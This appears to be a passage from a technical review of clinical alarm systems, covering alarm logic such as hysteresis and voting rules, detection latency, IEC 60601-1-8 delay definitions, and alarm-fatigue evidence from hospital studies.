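
### One event, one alarm

A monitor also has to remember whether it has already raised an alarm. Suppose it produces these seven scores during one seizure:

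| Rule | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.85 | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.6 | Off | New alarm | Off | New alarm | On | Off | New alarm | 3 |
| On at 0.6, off below 0.25 | Off | New alarm | On | On | On | On | On | 1 |
| On at 0.6, off below 0.25, with a restart after the fifth score | Off | New alarm | On | On | On | Off | New alarm | 2 |

Hysteresis, which means using a lower threshold for switching an alarm off than for switching it on, prevents the dips to 0.4 and 0.3 from ending the alarm. If the software restarts after the fifth score and loses its record of the active alarm, the score of 0.3 is too low to switch the alarm back on, but 0.85 sets off a second alarm for the same seizure. A test that scored each window separately would give identical results in all three cases.

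Saving the alarm's status before a restart keeps the program from repeating the alarm afterward. The program must then clear that status when staff connect a new patient, or it could treat the new patient's first seizure as part of the old alarm and stay silent.

Some detectors also flag a possible event before confirming it. *Detecting seizure onset and offset times using human intelligence* (Flynn, McCafferty and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that detects seizures in rats from the size of the brain's electrical signal. A single threshold works badly because the large waves of a seizure cross it repeatedly. The algorithm flags a possible seizure when the signal exceeds an upper threshold, and confirms it if the signal keeps exceeding a lower threshold often enough for a set period (two seconds in the paper's example). The seizure ends when the signal falls below the lower threshold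 and doesn't exceed the upper one for three seconds. The algorithm dates the seizure to the first crossing, but a live version couldn't confirm it until two seconds later.

Hysteresis can also merge events that should be separate. If the score stays at 0.3 between two seizures, the second seizure raises no new alarm. Rules that silence a monitor for a fixed time carry the same risk. *Prediction of hypotension events with physiologic vital sign signatures* uses a 15-minute silence for low blood pressure alarms in intensive care. Hüser, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *RMS*, silence their respiratory failure alarm for four hours, during which the model produces 48 scores. Their system resets when the patient recovers from an event and can raise another alarm 30 minutes later. It predicted 80% of events with a precision of 45%, but those figures are for the model and its silencing rule combined.

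A long refractory period, during which a monitor can't raise another alarm, can also make its false alarm rate look better than its underlying scores warrant. *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* (2026) uses a 30-minute refractory period, so the monitor can't raise more than two alarms an hour. In one configuration, it raised 1.24 false alarms an hour. At that rate, false alarms alone would keep it silent for about 37 minutes of each hour.

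Some papers apply different rules offline and live. For its event scores, *A foundation model with multi-variate parallel attention to generate neuronal activity* (2025) merges detections within five minutes of each other and deletes any shorter than 20 seconds. Its online rule reports a seizure when three of ten seconds are positive. A ten-second false detection would therefore trigger the online rule but disappear from the event scores. *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming* (2025), which describes a heart-monitoring patch, takes a majority vote over all the windows in a recording, roughly 7 to 35. For live use it recommends a rolling vote over 5 to 10 windows, which reacts faster but smooths out fewer errors.

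### Gaps and the patient's situation

Clips often contain an unbroken signal, but data from wearable devices have long gaps. According to *Evaluating Deep Multivariate Imputation Models on Wearable Device Data* (2026), measurements from the same sensor commonly go missing together, and the length of the gaps varies by orders of magnitude between channels. Deleting scattered single values from a complete recording is therefore a poor test of how a monitor handles gaps.

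The program needs a rule for handling the hidden state during a gap in the signal. In the earlier example with A = 0.9, filling ten missing steps with zeros would shrink the state by 65%, as if the signal had gone flat, while skipping the updates would leave it unchanged, as if no time had passed. Skipping may be reasonable for a one-second gap, but after an hour it would be safer to reset the state and show a clear notice that monitoring was interrupted.

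Gaps also depend on what the patient is doing. *OpenMHC* (2026) simulates people taking off a wearable before bed, and sensors losing the heart-rate signal during exercise or when the rate exceeds 160 beats a minute. Heart-rate data can therefore go missing when the heart rate is unusually high.

In hospital records, an old test result is the equivalent of a gap. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) recorded the live output of BEACON, which warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. In the eight hours before patients' circulation failed, the average risk score was 0.18 when the last test for lactate, a marker of poor circulation, was less than two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

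The researchers think BEACON partly treats recent testing as a sign that doctors are worried. The 72 patients in this analysis may also have differed in other ways, since doctors choose whom to test. Either way, staff could mistake a score of 0.01 for good news when it reflects old data. An earlier offline study found only a minor effect, but it excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing.

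BEACON also raised 16.5% of its alarms in the first hour after admission, when patients are often unstable, data are limited and doctors are already paying close attention. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later deteriorated and those who did not, so the unit now withholds those alarms from doctors.

Staff can set off alarms when they handle a patient. In *Audit of operational noise at the leicester royal infirmary aicu*, nurses recorded 200 alarms in intensive care over seven nights, and the auditors judged 39% of them inappropriate. About six of those came from staff taking blood through an arterial line. A monitor could avoid such alarms if staff could signal that they were taking blood, provided that it returned to normal afterwards.

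Noori and colleagues also followed 15 tetanus patients in Ho Chi Minh City. The patients' wearable monitor kept raising frequent alerts while they recovered. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few recovering patients, and that treatments such as magnesium alter the pulse wave. Test clips taken mostly from deteriorating patients would not expose this problem.

### Memory from one alarm to the next

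A monitor could also use its earlier alarms to judge new ones. The main argument is that a pattern that is alarming in one patient may be normal in another. *Personalization on a Budget* (2025) describes EpiSMART, a seizure detector that keeps adapting to one patient's EEG. It stores a limited number of past examples so that new learning doesn't erase the old. It needs about six and a half minutes of labelled signal and six updates a day.

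Clifford and colleagues deliberately left this kind of memory out of the 2015 competition. They used at most three alarms of each type from any patient, at least five minutes apart. They wrote that a program could use information from earlier alarms, but warned that this may be dangerous because errors would compound from one alarm to the next.

Suppose a program wrongly suppresses 10% of true alarms, and a patient has four true alarms. If the errors are independent, the program suppresses all four for one in 10,000 such patients. If it instead stores its first decision and repeats it, it suppresses all four for one in 10. The real difference would probably be smaller, because an unusual heartbeat could cause the same error four times even in a program without memory. The organisers gave a reason for caution, but their data don't show how large the effect would be.

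Errors can also carry over through staff. Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of BEACON's circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times. Noori and colleagues note that the patient's deterioration may have prompted both the alarm and the test. But if alarms do lead to tests, a false alarm can change BEACON's later scores, because the new result becomes one of its inputs.

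The risk depends on what the monitor stores. The recorded time of the last blood test stays correct even if the previous alarm was false, but a stored judgement that an alarm was false may be wrong, and the error will go undetected unless somebody checks. EpiSMART reduces this risk by learning from labelled signal, but labelling EEG takes specialist knowledge that few patients have access to at home every day.

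## Latency from the event to the response

Waiting for several windows to agree is one part of a monitor's latency. Papers often report only how long the model takes to compute a score, which is usually the shortest part.

### The parts of the delay

A seizure detector might score ten-second windows, move the window forward two seconds at a time and sound an alarm after eight positive windows in a row.

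| Stage | Cause of the delay | Time in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Onset to detectable change | A seizure can begin in a small area before it alters the signal at the electrodes | Not counted |
| Filling the window | A window contains nothing but seizure only after ten seconds | 10 s |
| Waiting for the next step | The seizure may begin just after the start of a window | 0 to 2 s |
| Agreement | Seven more windows have to follow at two-second steps | 14 s |
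| Filtering and transmission | Causal filters lag, and wireless links and networks take time | 2 s |
| Computation | The model scores the last window | About 0.05 s |
| Notification and response | Somebody has to notice the alarm, believe it and walk to the patient | Not counted |

The alarm comes about 26 to 28 seconds after the signal changes. In general,

alarm delay = w + u + (k − 1) × s + c

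where w is the window length, s is the step, u is the wait for the next step (between 0 and s), k is the number of windows that must agree, and c is the time for filtering, computation and transmission.

The ten seconds for filling the window are an assumption. If the model recognises a seizure that fills only six seconds of the window, the alarm comes four seconds sooner. A seizure that begins faintly may take longer to detect. The human response can easily take longer than all the other steps combined. If a nurse needs a minute to reach the bed, help arrives after almost 90 seconds, with the machine accounting for less than a third of the delay.

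### Computing time

*CLSP-REQA* (2026) describes a seizure prediction system meant to trigger an intervention automatically. The system takes an average of 7.48 milliseconds to process a ten-second window on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, and 47.71 milliseconds on a low-power device. The paper divides the ten seconds by the processing time to get a "real-time margin", which is about 210 for the low-power device.

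This margin means the device can keep up with the incoming signal, but it is a poor guide to how soon an alarm follows an event. In the 28-second example, 47.71 milliseconds is less than 0.2% of the delay, and with the A100 the alarm would come 0.04 seconds sooner. Shortening the step from two seconds to one would cut the delay by up to eight seconds, but the eight windows would then cover 17 seconds of signal instead of 24, so their agreement would be weaker evidence.

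Computing time becomes important when it exceeds the step. If each window takes three seconds to score and a new one arrives every two seconds, a program that skips no windows will be 20 minutes behind after an hour. Where the computation happens can also affect the delay. *Advanced Multimodal Learning for Seizure Detection and Prediction* (2026) lists wireless transfer, synchronisation between sensors and cloud computing as further sources of delay in wearable systems. Running the model on the wearable avoids sending the signal to a server, but the alarm still has to reach another person.

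A detector that needs more computation can still raise the alarm sooner. *Computationally efficient neural network classifiers for next generation closed loop neuromodulation therapy* (Kavoosi, Toth and colleagues, 2022) compared two seizure detectors for brain implants that respond to a seizure with electrical stimulation. One was a conventional filter that tracks signal strength between 8 and 22 Hz, and the other was a neural network with eight hidden units that had to give the same answer three times in a row. The network needed three times as many processor cycles per sample, but its average latency was 0.6 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for the filter.

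The filter lags because it has to smooth its output to keep the detector from switching on and off rapidly near the threshold. A faster processor would not remove that lag. The network uses much shorter stretches of signal. Each window has 20 samples, so three windows take less than a quarter of a second. But the filter was more accurate over much of the range of thresholds, and the recordings came from only two patients with 30 marked events. The study is therefore more useful for illustrating the difference between computing time and latency than for choosing a detector.

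### Speed against false alarms

A rolling vote raises an alarm if at least k of the latest N windows are positive. Its effect on false alarms depends on how long the errors last. Suppose a monitor makes a decision every two seconds, or 43,200 a day, and 1% of the decisions are false positives. The table shows what happens when the errors occur independently and when they come in runs of ten, as they might during chewing.

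| Positives required in a row | Added delay | False alarms per day, independent errors | False alarms per day, runs of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | About 430 | 43 |
| 2 | 2 s | 4 | 43 |
| 3 | 4 s | 0.04 | 43 |
| 8 | 14 s | Almost none | 43 |
| 11 | 20 s | Almost none | 0 |

Waiting a few seconds removes nearly all the false alarms if errors are independent, but if they come in runs of ten, waiting 14 seconds removes none and delays every alarm. Real errors fall between these two cases. Neighbouring ten-second windows at two-second steps share 80% of their signal, so their errors are far from independent. A developer therefore has to measure how long false detections last before choosing the rule.

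Requiring k positive windows out of N, instead of k in a row, makes the monitor less likely to miss an event. If the model recognises each seizure window with 90% probability, independently of the others, the chance that eight given windows are all positive is 43%, while the chance that at least eight of ten are positive is 93%. One or two missed windows can delay the alarm by up to two steps.

The detector in *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* uses the eight-of-ten rule with two-second windows and one-second steps, so its alarm can come no earlier than about nine seconds after onset. The median seizure in its dataset lasted 50 seconds, but the shortest lasted 11 and would be nearly over when the alarm came. The version adapted to each patient detected 63% of seizures and raised about five false alarms a day. Both figures were measured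 with the rule in place, so they don't show how many false alarms the added delay prevented.

*A foundation model with multi-variate parallel attention to generate neuronal activity* gives the delay from its three-in-ten rule as three seconds. That is the minimum, because the third positive second can come nine seconds after the first if they are scattered. The paper argues that events shorter than three seconds can be ignored because neurologists often disagree about them.

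*On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming* gives a rule of thumb for heart monitoring that N, the number of windows in the vote, times the step should roughly equal the shortest event of interest, as long as the delay stays acceptable. With the paper's three-second windows and one-second steps, a majority of nine windows could raise an alarm after seven seconds. The rule is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't account for how long errors last. If movement disturbs the signal for longer than the shortest event, no value of N removes the false alarms without missing some real events.

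Conventional monitors make the same trade with a fixed waiting time. In Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management*, which covers general hospital wards, a 15-second delay reduced low-oxygen alarms by 71% at a threshold of 80% saturation, fast-pulse alarms by 80%, and slow-pulse alarms by 81%. Most crossings of these limits must therefore have lasted less than 15 seconds. These figures include all alarms, so they do not show that every alarm removed was false or harmless.

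### How the alarm standard defines delay

IEC 60601-1-8 is the international standard for alarm systems in medical electrical equipment. Its 2020 edition, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), has a clause called "Disclosure of delays". Har-El's *Subclause 6.4* reproduces the explanation of this clause along with a consultant's comments in Hebrew. The explanation uses three times:

- t1 is when a valid triggering event occurs in the patient.
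- t2 is when the alarm system determines that an alarm condition exists.
- t3 is when the alarm system begins to produce the sound or light.

The alarm condition delay is t2 − t1, and the alarm signal generation delay is t3 − t2. Their sum, t3 − t1, is the alarm system's overall delay. Windows, votes and artefact rejection add to the first delay, while networks and paging systems add mostly to the second. In the 28-second example, nearly all the delay is alarm condition delay.

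For a monitor that measures only at intervals, the alarm condition delay also includes the time between measurements. If a cuff measures blood pressure every 15 minutes, a sudden drop can go undetected for almost 15 minutes, even if the alarm sounds immediately after the next reading.

The definition of t1 leaves out some of the time a patient spends in danger. For asystole, the triggering event occurs only once the heartbeat has been absent for a defined period. Suppose that period is four seconds, the monitor recognises the condition two seconds later, and the nurse's phone rings three seconds after that. The alarm system's delay is five seconds, but the patient has had no heartbeat for nine. The delay also excludes the response, because it ends at t3, when the signal starts, rather than when somebody hears it.

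Har-El's *A.1 General guidance* for IEC 60601-1-8 lists a deliberate alarm condition delay among the ways to reduce false alarms. The commentary on the disclosure clause objects to relying on users to know about long gaps between measurements. It argues instead for a maximum delay of 10–20% of the time within which treatment has to begin, which would be 30 to 60 seconds if that time were five minutes. This limit would protect patients whose nurses had not read the manual. But somebody would have to set the treatment time for each condition, and the standard does not specify which conditions should set off an alarm.

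*Appendix Tool 1 and 2* (2025), a guideline from the Dutch Society for Medical Physics (NVKF), recommends that hospitals specify the maximum time from the source of the alarm to the carer's mobile device, ideally no more than ten seconds, excluding delays that users set on purpose. The society lists this among the measures a hospital "may consider", not those it strongly advises. The ten seconds start when the alarm occurs, so if a monitor takes 26 seconds to recognise a seizure, its alert could meet the target and still reach the nurse 36 seconds after the seizure began.

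The appendix also recommends automatically passing an unanswered alarm to a second carer. If the system waits a minute before doing so, the patient waits at least a minute longer whenever the first carer is busy. To measure the delay in live use, a hospital needs the times of the event, the alarm, its delivery and the response on synchronised clocks. Some of these times can come from the logs, delivery receipts and escalation times that alarm systems should provide, according to the appendix. An expert still has to identify the start of the event by reviewing the signal or video, and an observer or a bedside button has to record when help arrives.

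### Why averages mislead

*Automatic epileptic seizure detection based on persistent homology* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average latency of 1.22 seconds over 181 seizures. The detector recognised 73% of the seizures with zero latency and 95% within five seconds. One seizure took 48 seconds to detect, which is more than a fifth of the total delay of about 220 seconds. (The paper gives 45 seconds for this seizure, but the times it quotes from the recording are 48 seconds apart.) The average therefore doesn't show that most seizures were detected immediately, or that one had a dangerously long delay.

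Mean latency can also improve when a monitor misses events, because the mean includes only the events that the monitor detected. If this detector had missed the slow seizure, its mean latency would have fallen to 0.96 seconds. The share of all events that set off an alarm within a deadline, with missed events counted as late, is a more informative measure.

The latencies of zero also need correcting. A zero apparently means that the detector flagged the first window of the seizure, but each window lasts two seconds, so a live monitor could not have a complete window of seizure until two seconds after onset. Adding two seconds to every case would raise the mean latency to 3.2 seconds.

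The latency test also does not include a false alarm rate. Wang and colleagues trained the model on all but one of the patient's seizures and all the seizure-free samples, then tested it on the remaining seizure. A detector that always reported a seizure would have had a latency of zero in this test. In a separate test on windows, specificity was 97.4%. If that held in continuous use, the model would wrongly flag about 1,100 windows a day. A developer would probably have to add a vote to make the monitor usable, which would increase the latency.

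Software failures can produce an even longer tail. Major and Aphinyanaphongs (2020), in *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model...*, ran a model live at three New York hospitals. It estimated each newly admitted adult's risk of dying or entering hospice care within 60 days. Over nine months, it made 41,728 predictions:

| Time from admission to prediction | Result |
|---|---|
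| Median | 1.3 minutes |
| Share within 5 minutes | 68% |
| Slowest quarter | More than 32 minutes |
| Share over 6 hours | Under 8% |

The longest delays came from database downtime. If 7% of the predictions had taken six hours, they alone would have raised the mean to at least 25 minutes, about 20 times the median. Downtime also delays predictions for many patients at once, so a hospital can't treat these delays as rare accidents spread evenly over the year.

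For this model, the long delays in the tail probably did little harm. Among the patients it flagged who died or entered hospice care, the median time to either event was 25 days. The model also used only data from before the day of admission, which avoided most of the problem of late entries. The same delays would be unacceptable for a model meant to warn of a cardiac arrest in the next hour. The measurement ends with the prediction, so it doesn't include the time a doctor would need to see the prediction and act on it.

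According to the alarm standard's explanation in Har-El's *Definition 3.10*, when the signal generation delay is significant, users need to know the distribution of delay times as well as the mean, because the maximum can't always be determined. For alarms that pass through a network, the figures should describe a typical installation. The consultant calls this requirement infuriating, arguing that manufacturers could shorten the delay instead of making users memorise its statistics. That is a fair objection to relying on nurses to remember the figures, but hospital engineers still need the distribution to choose equipment and plan for failures.

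### Deadlines for different uses

Whether 28 seconds is too long depends on the event. NVKF's *Guideline for Patient Monitoring and Medical Alarm Systems in hospitals* (2025) distinguishes patient monitoring, in which an alarm requires immediate action, from "signaling", in which repeated measurements show a change that calls for different treatment but poses no immediate danger. Under the guideline, an early warning score displayed in a patient's record is signaling rather than an alarm.

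| Use | Relevant time | Effect of a 28-second alarm delay |
|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening heart rhythm | Alarm within 10 seconds of onset | Far too late |
| Seizure | Seconds for stimulation, up to minutes for a carer | Too late for some uses and short seizures |
| Fall | About half a minute to see whether the person gets up | Usually acceptable |
| Sepsis | Hours | Negligible |

The ten-second rule comes from the American cardiac monitor standard ANSI/AAMI EC13. Clifford and colleagues used its 2002 version in their competition, so the event that set off each alarm had to begin no more than ten seconds before the alarm. A monitor needs part of that time to establish that the event meets its definition. Asystole requires four seconds without a heartbeat. Extreme tachycardia requires 17 consecutive beats at more than 140 a minute, which takes about seven seconds and leaves about three for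 everything else. A model that needs a full ten-second window of abnormal rhythm can't meet the rule, and waiting another 30 seconds to verify the alarm would break it.

How quickly a seizure monitor must respond depends on what the response is for. An implant designed to stop a seizure has to act within seconds. A carer who needs to turn a patient on their side or prevent an injury has perhaps a minute, as many seizures are over by then. Doctors generally treat a convulsive seizure that lasts five minutes as an emergency, so an alarm after 28 seconds still leaves time to fetch medication. A monitor that only counts seizures for the next clinic visit doesn't need to detect them in real time.

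For falls, Aderinola and colleagues cite earlier research that linked failure to get up within 24.5 seconds to more serious outcomes. This association suggests that a fall monitor could wait about 25 seconds to see whether the person gets up, then call for help with more confidence. The wait would be short compared with the time a relative needs to reach the house. The association does not mean that help has to arrive within 24.5 seconds, which would be impossible in most homes, and a person who gets up may still be hurt.

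Guidelines for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, generally call for antibiotics within one to three hours of recognition, depending on how ill the patient is. On that scale, seconds of computation and transmission are negligible, but a model that runs only once an hour adds a delay of 30 minutes on average and up to an hour. Late entry of vital signs can add more.

### Alarms that seem to come before the event

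Some evaluations report negative latencies, as if the alarm came before the event. This can happen when the evaluator dates the alarm to the start of the window. Aderinola and colleagues define the delay of a fall alarm as the start of the detected window minus the time of impact. Their ideal window begins one second before the impact, so a perfect detection has a delay of −1 second. But a live monitor could not have raised the alarm until the window was complete, which is nine seconds after the impact for a ten-second window and 59 seconds after it for a 60-second window.

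Wang and colleagues' example of a continuous recording has the same feature. The marked seizure began at 50 seconds and the detector's output began at 49. If 49 seconds was the start of a two-second window, the monitor would not have had all of that window's data until 51 seconds, one second after the onset.

The scoring tolerance can also count an unrelated alarm as an early detection. Under the fall protocol, the accepted period starts one second before the impact. A 60-second window that ends at the impact overlaps this period by one second and counts as correct, although its high score may come from something the person did a minute earlier. When Aderinola and colleagues started the accepted period 20 seconds plus one window length before the impact, F1 rose in 12 of 100 results, by as much as 0.065, and stayed the same in the rest. The 30 seconds that SzCORE allows before a marked seizure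 can have the same effect.

An alarm can also appear early because the expert marked the onset late. In Wang and colleagues' 48-second case, the expert may instead have marked the onset too early. The EEG stayed steady after the marked onset and changed visibly only when the detector responded, and they suggest that the label may be wrong. If experts can disagree about an onset by several seconds, a one-second difference between two detectors' average latencies means little.

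Genuine early signs are also possible. Durgam and colleagues saw the score rise early in one recording, but it had not yet reached the alarm threshold. A single example also can't establish that the model gives 15 seconds of warning.

To test such a claim, an evaluator should date each alarm to the moment the monitor had all the data it needed, then add the time for computation and transmission. If some alarms are still early, the evaluator has to compare their number with the number expected by chance. A monitor that raises 14 false alarms a day at random times would raise one in the 30 seconds before a given seizure about 0.5% of the time. With eight false alarms a day and a 30-minute warning period, as in some seizure prediction studies, the chance is about 15%, so a few correct warnings would be weak evidence that the monitor can predict seizures.

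## Alarm burden in hospital and at home

Eight false alarms a day per patient may be too many for a nurse who looks after several patients, many of whom already have other equipment that sounds alarms. At home, one or two relatives may have to answer every alarm, day and night.

### Correct alarms that need no response

Many alarms that take up staff time are correct. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 40 children in a Philadelphia hospital, half in intensive care and half on a general ward. They counted an alarm as valid if it correctly identified the child's physical state. They counted a valid alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation.

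| Alarm | Unit | Number | Valid | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Intensive care | 194 | 95% | 1% |
| Oxygen saturation | Intensive care | 197 | 83% | 39% |
| Heart rate | Ward | 266 | 87% | 0% |
| Oxygen saturation | Ward | 590 | 24% | 2% |
| All clinical alarms | Intensive care | 1,014 | 76% | 13% |
| All clinical alarms | Ward | 1,431 | 39% | 1% |

An error-free heart-rate monitor would have removed only 5% of the heart-rate alarms in intensive care. Better signal processing would have helped much more with oxygen alarms on the ward, three quarters of which were invalid.

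Other remedies suit other kinds of alarm. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, stored every alarm from five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. Their examples cover four kinds:

| Kind of alarm | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False | Movement such as tooth-brushing disturbs six of the seven ECG signals, and the monitor reports a dangerous rhythm | Check the undisturbed signal too |
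| True but not actionable | A run of fast beats from the lower heart chambers (ventricular tachycardia) ends by itself within seconds | Wait before sounding, or show a silent message |
| Repeated | A patient with a lasting irregular rhythm sets off about 211 alarms an hour for six days | Alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops, and adjust the patient's limits |
| Actionable | Ventricular tachycardia lasts 30 seconds or longer | Keep the alarm |

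The kinds can overlap, since a false alarm can also repeat. The 30-second limit comes from treatment guidelines, which do not recommend drugs for shorter runs. A short run may still be a reason to check the patient's blood potassium, so some alarms in the second row are useful but not urgent.

Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, leaving out one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of them lasted 30 seconds or more, long enough to call for treatment. Those 12 occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

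### From one patient to a ward

False alarm rates for a single patient give a poor idea of what staff will hear. At its default threshold, the best fall detector in the costream comparison raised 0.35 false alarms an hour. On a ward with 20 monitored patients,

0.35 × 24 = 8.4 false alarms per patient per day

8.4 × 20 = 168 false alarms on the ward per day

1,440 minutes / 168 ≈ one every 9 minutes

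If each false alarm takes three minutes to answer, the ward's nurses spend a total of 8.4 hours a day on them. A nurse with five patients would receive 21 in a 12-hour shift. To limit that nurse to one a shift, the monitor could produce no more than 0.4 false alarms per patient per day. That is less than a third of the rate of the winning seizure detector in the SzCORE challenge.

This calculation spreads the alarms evenly, but real alarms cluster in a few patients. One child in the Philadelphia study had 1,430 alarms in five hours, while the median filming session had 75. A ward could therefore meet its target on average and still have one patient whose alarms take up most of a nurse's attention.

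The effect of a new monitor also depends on how many alarms a unit already has. An extra 8.4 alarms a day would add under 5% to the audible alarms at a bed in San Francisco, but on a quiet ward they could be most of the alarms nurses hear.

### Alarm counts from hospitals

The San Francisco units had 2.56 million alarms in the month, most of them silent messages on a screen. The other 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed, or one every seven seconds across the five units.

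Drew and colleagues also reviewed 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. These alarms were of six types that made up about 3% of audible alarms, so the figure is not the false alarm rate for intensive care as a whole. The rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation to 97% for slow rhythms from the lower chambers. One patient accounted for 45% of the 12,671 alarms. That patient's heartbeats looked very small in six of the seven ECG signals, and the monitor repeatedly failed to count them even though the seventh signal was large enough.

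*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. The two larger departments averaged one every 30 seconds, or 17 to 18 an hour for each nurse. About 86% were technical alarms, which sound when a sensor is loose or its signal is too poor to read. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest were true.

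Some technical alarms warn that monitoring has stopped, though they are easy to dismiss as noise. If interference lasted long enough, the San Francisco monitors suspended all rhythm detection, including detection of rhythms that kill within minutes. Software that silenced every technical alarm would hide the interruption from staff.

Alarm settings can matter as much as sensors. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 49 premature babies in a Nairobi newborn unit in 2021 and 2022. The monitors produced 565,413 clinical alarms in 16,212 hours, about 35 an hour for each baby, though fewer than half were audible. More than half of the oxygen alarms were for readings above the upper limit of 96%. Too much oxygen can harm a premature baby who is receiving extra oxygen, but a high reading is normal in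 a baby breathing ordinary air. The study's protocol recommended turning off the upper limit for babies breathing ordinary air, but staff did not always do so.

Masabo and colleagues also found that 87% of the alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, and they recommend longer delays before an alarm sounds. But a short alarm may still signal a real problem. The babies were at risk of pauses in breathing, and someone may have ended an alarm by rousing the baby. The data don't include what staff did, so it is unclear how many useful alarms a longer delay would remove.

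Combining several vital signs into one score may produce far fewer alarms. *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* (2025) covers 1,529 general-ward patients whose monitors calculated such a score. The score was at alarm level for 0.5% of the monitored minutes, or about six minutes per patient per day. This figure is not directly comparable with the others, because six minutes could be one alarm or a dozen, and because ward patients are more stable than patients in intensive care.

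### Where the familiar figures come from

Papers on alarm software often open with striking numbers, such as 350 alarms per patient per day in hospitals. Ramachandran uses this number to introduce the alarm filter described earlier. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* traces it to a 12-day analysis at one hospital, Johns Hopkins in Baltimore, where the average was 350 alarms per bed per day and one intensive care unit had 771.

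The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, warned in 2013 that 85–99% of alarms are clinically insignificant, according to *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026). A 2026 review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, gives 72–99% for earlier observational studies. Such ranges include both false alarms and true alarms that needed no action, although readers often take them as rates of false alarms alone.

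Lawless published one of the oldest alarm counts in 1994, covering seven days in a children's intensive care unit. According to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, staff recorded 2,176 alarms. They judged 68% false, attributed 26% to their own handling of the patient, and changed treatment after 5%. The study's false-alarm rate is therefore 68% or almost 95%, depending on how a false alarm is defined.

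In two widely cited counts, the US Food and Drug Administration catalogued 566 alarm-related deaths between 2005 and 2008, and the Joint Commission received reports of 80 over a few years before its 2013 warning. An alarm-related report can concern an alarm that failed to sound or that somebody had switched off, so the 566 is not a count of deaths from ignored alarms, although people sometimes describe it that way. A report also does not prove that the alarm problem caused the death. The true number of deaths from alarm problems could therefore be lower than reported, but it could also be higher because hospitals probably fail to report many cases.

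Before one patient died in 2010, the monitor raised several alarms for a low heart rate before the heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. According to Drew and colleagues, the federal agency that investigated the death concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed.

### Slower responses after many alarms

Alarm fatigue means that people who hear many alarms become less sensitive to them and respond late or not at all. In laboratory experiments, people quickly learn to ignore an unreliable alarm. Hospital evidence is harder to interpret, because a nurse who comes late may be busy with another patient.

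Bonafide and colleagues used their videos to time how long a nurse took to enter the room or look in through a window or door. They analysed 647 alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and grouped them by how many non-actionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters within |
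|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, responses became slower with each step up in the number of preceding alarms. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed, but the slowest quarter of responses took much longer after 80 or more alarms. This top group is small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

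The results fit alarm fatigue but do not establish it. The study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse who has just checked a child four times may have good reason to believe the fifth alarm needs no action. Four of the 36 nurses said they had responded faster because of the cameras, so responses may be slower without them.

A later, larger video study covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of recording. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes and that 50 of the 11,745 alarms (0.4%) were actionable. At that rate, a nurse would answer about 235 alarms for each one that required action.

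Staff may still respond quickly to the most serious alarms. In the Swedish emergency departments, staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms on the monitor and 132 seconds to confirm those at the next level. Johansson and colleagues estimated that an extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of about 0.8 seconds for the most severe alarms and 21 seconds for the next level. Staff can confirm an alarm just by pressing a button, so these times don't show how soon anybody examined the patient. But staff seem to prioritize alarms by level, which suggests that a new monitor should use its urgent sound only for urgent events.

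### Nurses' accounts of AI alerts

Response times leave out the work that an alert interrupts. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, describes a night shift worked by Susan, a fictional composite of real nurses. While Susan is checking on one patient, a remote "virtual nurse" sends an alert directing her to another who is at risk of falling. Even if the alert is correct, it delays the first patient's check, and false alarm rates don't measure that delay.

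According to the Chinese news service Gelonghui (2026), the report draws on focus groups with 16 nurses from six states and a workshop attended by about 60, all members of the union National Nurses United. Wells and Park accept that they cannot tell how common the nurses' experiences are. Union members may also have more complaints than other nurses, or feel freer to voice them.

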